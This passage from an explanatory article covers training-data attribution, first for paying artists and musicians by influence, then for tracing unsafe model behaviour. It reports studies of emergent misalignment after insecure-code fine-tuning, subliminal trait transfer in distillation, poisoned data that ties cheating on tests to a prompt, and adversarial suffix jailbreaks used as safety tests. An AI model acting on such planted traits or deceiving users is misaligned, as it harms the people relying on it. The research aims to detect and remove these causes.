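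Wang and colleagues tested the rule with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They started from a model trained on other artists and fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four. The rule gave the largest share to the artist whose style the picture resembled, and it rewarded the artists involved when a picture mixed styles. When a picture was unrelated to all four, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues see this as fair, but it happens partly because the formula always divides the whole payment among the four artists, even if together they contributed almost nothing.

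Calculating exact values requires only 16 models for four owners but far too many for thousands of owners, so Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a few large owners. They also suggest calculating shares for a small sample of sales and applying the averages to the rest.

Deng and colleagues want to pay musicians in a similar way, using attribution methods that don't require retraining. They base their proposal on YouTube's Content ID, which matches music in uploaded videos to existing recordings and lets the music's owners claim part of the revenue. Their "Generative Content ID" would instead estimate how much each training track influenced a new song. They report that the estimates correlate reasonably well with the results of retraining. Similarity between songs identified the most influential tracks but was otherwise a poor guide to influence, so they advise against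 basing royalties on it.

The argument for royalties is that creators earn more as the product grows. A one-time license is simpler, but it pays the same whether the generator has a thousand users or a hundred million. Paying for influence would also give creators a reason to contribute work that models lack, since unusual material should earn more than another copy of something common.

### Could such payments be trusted?

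Finding influential works is easier than deciding how much to pay for each one, especially when the owner is small. Wang and colleagues expect small owners' estimated shares to be noisy. If an owner deserves a 0.1% share and the typical error is 0.5 percentage points, the owner could easily get nothing or six times the correct amount.

Averaging over many sales doesn't fully solve this, because the formula sets negative values to zero. An owner who contributed nothing is paid when the error is positive but loses nothing when it is negative. Noise therefore moves money from large contributors to irrelevant ones, and people could exploit this by registering many small collections.

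Copying is an easier way to cheat. Identical works split the credit, so someone who registered nine copies of another person's song under nine names would collect 90% of its value. Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest, and note that a dishonest one could also pad a collection with public-domain or AI-generated images. A payment scheme would need to check ownership and remove duplicates before calculating payments.

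Developers could also influence the results, because their choice of loss, noise levels or damping can change the scores. Deng and colleagues found in simulations that the payment rule strongly affects how concentrated musicians' income is. Creators can't check the calculation, because it requires the training data and usually the model's parameters. Unless an auditor or a collecting society gets access to both, the developer will decide how much it owes each creator.

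Simpler usage-based schemes avoid much of this. Spotify pools its revenue and divides it among owners in proportion to their share of all streams. SoundCloud and Deezer divide each subscriber's fee among the artists that person played. Streams are easy to count, but a generated song has no comparable count of the training tracks it used. A developer could instead pay a fixed share of its revenue into a pool and divide it among creators according to how much licensed work each supplied. Creators' income would then grow with the product's revenue, but the scheme would reward quantity over quality and would need safeguards against creators padding their submissions.

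Attribution is most useful when a model relies on a few distinct collections, such as the catalogs of four record labels. With thousands of interchangeable contributors, payments based on Shapley values would be nearly equal, so a flat rate would pay about the same without the calculation.

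## Can attribution explain and fix unsafe behavior?

Planted examples are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to find out why a model started giving dangerous advice if nobody planted the cause. The training examples may all look harmless or all look equally bad, and in either case reading them won't show which ones caused the advice.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could also make it deceptive and willing to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from narrow bad examples to broad bad behavior. One explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate malicious characters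 before fine-tuning, and that acting like one is an easy way to lower the loss on the bad examples.

Text search is little help here, because a program that sets unsafe file permissions shares no words with an answer about robbing a bank. Gradients can reveal a connection. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers to ordinary questions from two models that had trained on insecure code. They compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones. A random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model (chance would give 50%). But the models had trained only on the insecure programs, so part of the difference may reflect which programs they had seen before.

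### Measuring a trait instead of an answer

A bad answer usually includes content unrelated to what makes it bad. *Concept Influence*, by researchers at FAR.AI, EleutherAI and the University of Toronto, describes a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food among the most influential topics in the training data.

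The paper's method replaces the loss on the answer with the strength of a trait inside the model. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction $v$ in these numbers that separates, say, evil answers from ordinary ones. If $a(q)$ stands for the activations on a text $q$, the inner product $v \cdot a(q)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. The score of training example $z$ is then

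$$\text{score}(z) = -\nabla_\theta\left(v \cdot a(q)\right)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This is the influence formula with a different measured output. The minus sign, which the paper leaves out, makes the score positive for examples that strengthen the trait.

Simpler methods, called probes, follow from this formula in four steps:

1. **Drop the curvature.** Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, as TracIn does.
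2. **Apply the chain rule.** Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ hold the derivatives of the activations on $q$ and $z$ with respect to the parameters, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to its activations. The score becomes $-v^\top J_q J_z^\top g_z$.
3. **Drop the parameters.** Treat $J_q J_z^\top$ as the identity too. This leaves $v \cdot (-g_z)$, which is large if the change in activations that would lower the loss on $z$ points along the trait direction.
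4. **Avoid the gradient.** Replace $-g_z$ with the activations on the training answer minus those on the answer the model would have written itself. The result is a method called projection difference.

An even simpler method, the vector filter, ignores the model's own answer and uses only $v \cdot a$ for the training answer. Suppose that in one example the training answer measures 3 along the trait direction and the model's own answer measures 2.5, while in another the training answer measures 2 and the model's own measures 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. Projection difference scores them 0.5 and 2, which makes more sense because training on the first would change the model little.

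The derivation shows what the probes leave out but not how large the resulting error could be, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the models, and had a language model rate their answers for evil and sycophancy (excessive flattery).

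Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The probes also did well when the harmful examples were similar to the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but became unreliable when the examples and questions were very different. On math solutions with deliberate mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

Only the two probes, the vector filter and projection difference, are faster than ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 with projection difference, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. The last two figures exclude the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian.

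The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest kept the instruction score at 67 and gave an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data.

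### When every example is bad

A content filter can often separate harmful examples from harmless ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by using only bad examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice, then asked it each of 44 questions ten times. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9, and those below 3 counted as misaligned.

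For the query, they combined the gradients of all the answers, giving misaligned and aligned answers opposite signs. This cancels what the answers have in common, such as being in English. They then removed a fifth of the training data in different ways and retrained 12 times for each, varying the starting parameters and the data order:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
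| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that a classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that a classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |

The classifier was WildGuard, which detects harmful requests and answers. It labeled all the advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence. When they mixed in good advice, WildGuard separated it from the bad advice almost perfectly, and filtering with WildGuard changed misalignment about as much as filtering with EK-FAC did.

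The influence ranking also predicted misalignment across its whole range. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. But even low-influence examples made the model misaligned, so removing the top fifth is a poor fix. Part of the difference in misalignment may come from how well the model learned to give bad advice. After training on only the least influential fifth, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

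These scores identify the important examples but don't explain why they matter. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential harm. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing data by these ratings had less effect than choosing it by influence.

Which examples mattered also depended on the model. For car advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models' scores was 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was usually in the right direction but smaller than with OLMo's own scores.

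### When every example looks harmless

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also weaken a model's safety training. Reddy and colleagues, at the data company DatologyAI, searched Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, for those responsible. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. To save compute, they used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took gradients from its last four blocks of layers, and ignored curvature. The computation took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

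They then removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe answers and fine-tuned three small models on the rest, with three random seeds each. To test safety, they added a string of characters to each harmful request, chosen by an optimization program to make the model comply. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | All data | Filtered by a language-model judge | Filtered by gradients |
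|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, and for Qwen it is about 11 percentage points. Gradient filtering also beat random removal and an earlier gradient method. It gave the lowest success rate for a second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns. Results on tests of knowledge, coding, mathematics and medicine were usually close to those of models trained on all the data. The judge rated how safe each example's content was, so a judge that checked for habits of easy compliance might have done better.

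The removed examples contained more Python error messages, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. They haven't tested this by removing only those kinds of example.

Rosser and Lee had less success with seven behaviors that appeared when they fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, other activation-based methods and a language-model judge. Removing the top 10% or 25% generally did no better than removing random examples, except in the case of refusals of harmful requests. The model told users that their feelings were "valid" just as often when the top 10% was removed, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase. The model also kept using bold formatting after they deleted it from every example.

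Rosser and Lee's best explanation is that the model had already learned to act like an assistant before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant data brings out the whole set of habits. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them. When they started from an earlier checkpoint, filtering worked somewhat better for the two habits they tested. Ranking the fine-tuning data cannot find a cause that lies in an earlier stage of training.

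### Traits inherited from another model

Developers often train a student model on answers from a teacher model, a process called distillation. The student can inherit unwanted traits even if the answers look clean, which researchers call subliminal learning. In one study, Anthropic describes a student that came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls. This happened only when both models started from the same base model.

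In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported in *GhostBusters* that gradients can help identify such a trait without anyone saying what to look for. They used datasets in which a teacher with a hidden preference had answered ordinary requests, and clean versions for comparison. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, 63% of the student's responses mentioned the teacher's preference before any answers were replaced. Replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with clean ones lowered that share to 31% when the answers were selected with the team's new method, SwapMagic, to 37% with MAGIC and to 54% with a language-model judge. Replacing random answers lowered it only to 61%.

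If these figures are right, differentiating through training is worth the compute in cases like this, because a judge would notice little in the examples. But a developer rarely has a matching clean version of each suspicious answer.

An example's effect can also depend on the data around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating on programming tests, each with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like a model without this training. When they added clean examples with a normal prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, misalignment under the special prompt rose to 16%. They argue that the contrast taught the model to link bad behavior with that prompt. A judge that reads one example at a time would miss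 this effect, and a method that adds up separate influence scores could miss it too.

### Learning from a model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own attempts at a task. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution could find the attempts that taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model first learned the link in a short round of fine-tuning, and some early attempts containing "QZXBT" then received extra reward. In a similar earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded attempts weakened the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random attempts had no effect, so the rewarded attempts had helped cause the behavior.

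The table shows precision, the share of the top-ranked attempts that had received the extra reward:

| Training run | Best attribution method | Size of the gradient alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.392 | 0.396 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.086 |

The attribution methods look less impressive when compared with the size of the gradient, which ignores the behavior. The training program compared attempts in groups of four, and a group whose rewards were all equal did not change the model. The extra reward made the rewards within groups unequal, which produced larger gradients. The methods were therefore mostly detecting which steps had changed the model.

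Every attempt in a step also shared one gradient, so Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each attempt in a new set. After an adjustment for the probability the model assigned to each text, gradient direction picked the attempt with "QZXBT" over one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where chance is 50%. When the second model was tested on a fresh set of its attempts, its rate fell from 62% to 53%. A study based on one run could have concluded either that gradient direction identifies attempts with "QZXBT" or that it does not.

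Gradients for the "QZXBT" tokens alone did point in the expected direction in all three runs, probably because the rest of the response no longer outweighed them. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from ordinary training text. It found standard influence functions ineffective at finding harmful records, and adapted them to find harmful tokens instead. But a text search could have found "QZXBT" too, and the token approach is untested on behavior that spreads across a whole response, such as flattery.

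### Is a judge good enough?

A language-model judge needs no access to the model's parameters, and a probe needs no gradients. Rosser and Lee compared these tools with EK-FAC on a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed half the data before retraining:

| Method | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
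| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Other activation-based method | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

When the harmful examples are visibly different, a judge is the obvious first choice, and unlike a gradient, it can explain its ratings. A probe suits larger datasets because it needs less compute. Gradient methods are easier to justify when a judge would rate all the examples about the same, as with Paulo and colleagues' bad advice and Tulu 3. Even then, plain gradient similarity may be enough, since they found EK-FAC only slightly better.

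In most of these comparisons, researchers introduced the harm themselves. The interpretability company Goodfire instead studied a harmful behavior that arose unintentionally in OLMo 2 during preference training, which teaches a model to favor one of two answers. The researchers ranked the training pairs, then removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and retrained the model. Paulo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that filtering a real training set can reduce misalignment.

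### What frontier models would require

Outside researchers can't study the most capable models this way. Attribution requires the training data as well as the model's parameters, and a proper check also requires the checkpoint from before the suspect stage of training. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to keep the text of the model's attempts and their rewards. Nautiyal's logs contained only coded fingerprints of the text, so the analysis had to use newly generated attempts.

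Developers could let auditors test a model without handing over its training data. An auditor could submit examples of bad behavior, and the developer could score each training example for its influence on that behavior, remove the top-ranked ones and retrain. The auditor would also need to see what happens when the developer instead removes random examples, or those with the largest gradients, with several runs of each test. Without these comparisons, neither side could tell whether the ranking had found the cause.

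Scoring a fine-tuning set is already practical, but retraining a frontier model repeatedly is not. A smaller model could stand in for the large one. Reddy and colleagues' filter worked on models larger than the one that computed it, but Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores lose much of their value when they come from a different model, so the developer would have to retrain the full-size model at least once to confirm the result. Rosser and Lee suspect that many of OLMo 3's habits began in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For a behavior that began there, the retraining run would have to start earlier and would take far more compute.
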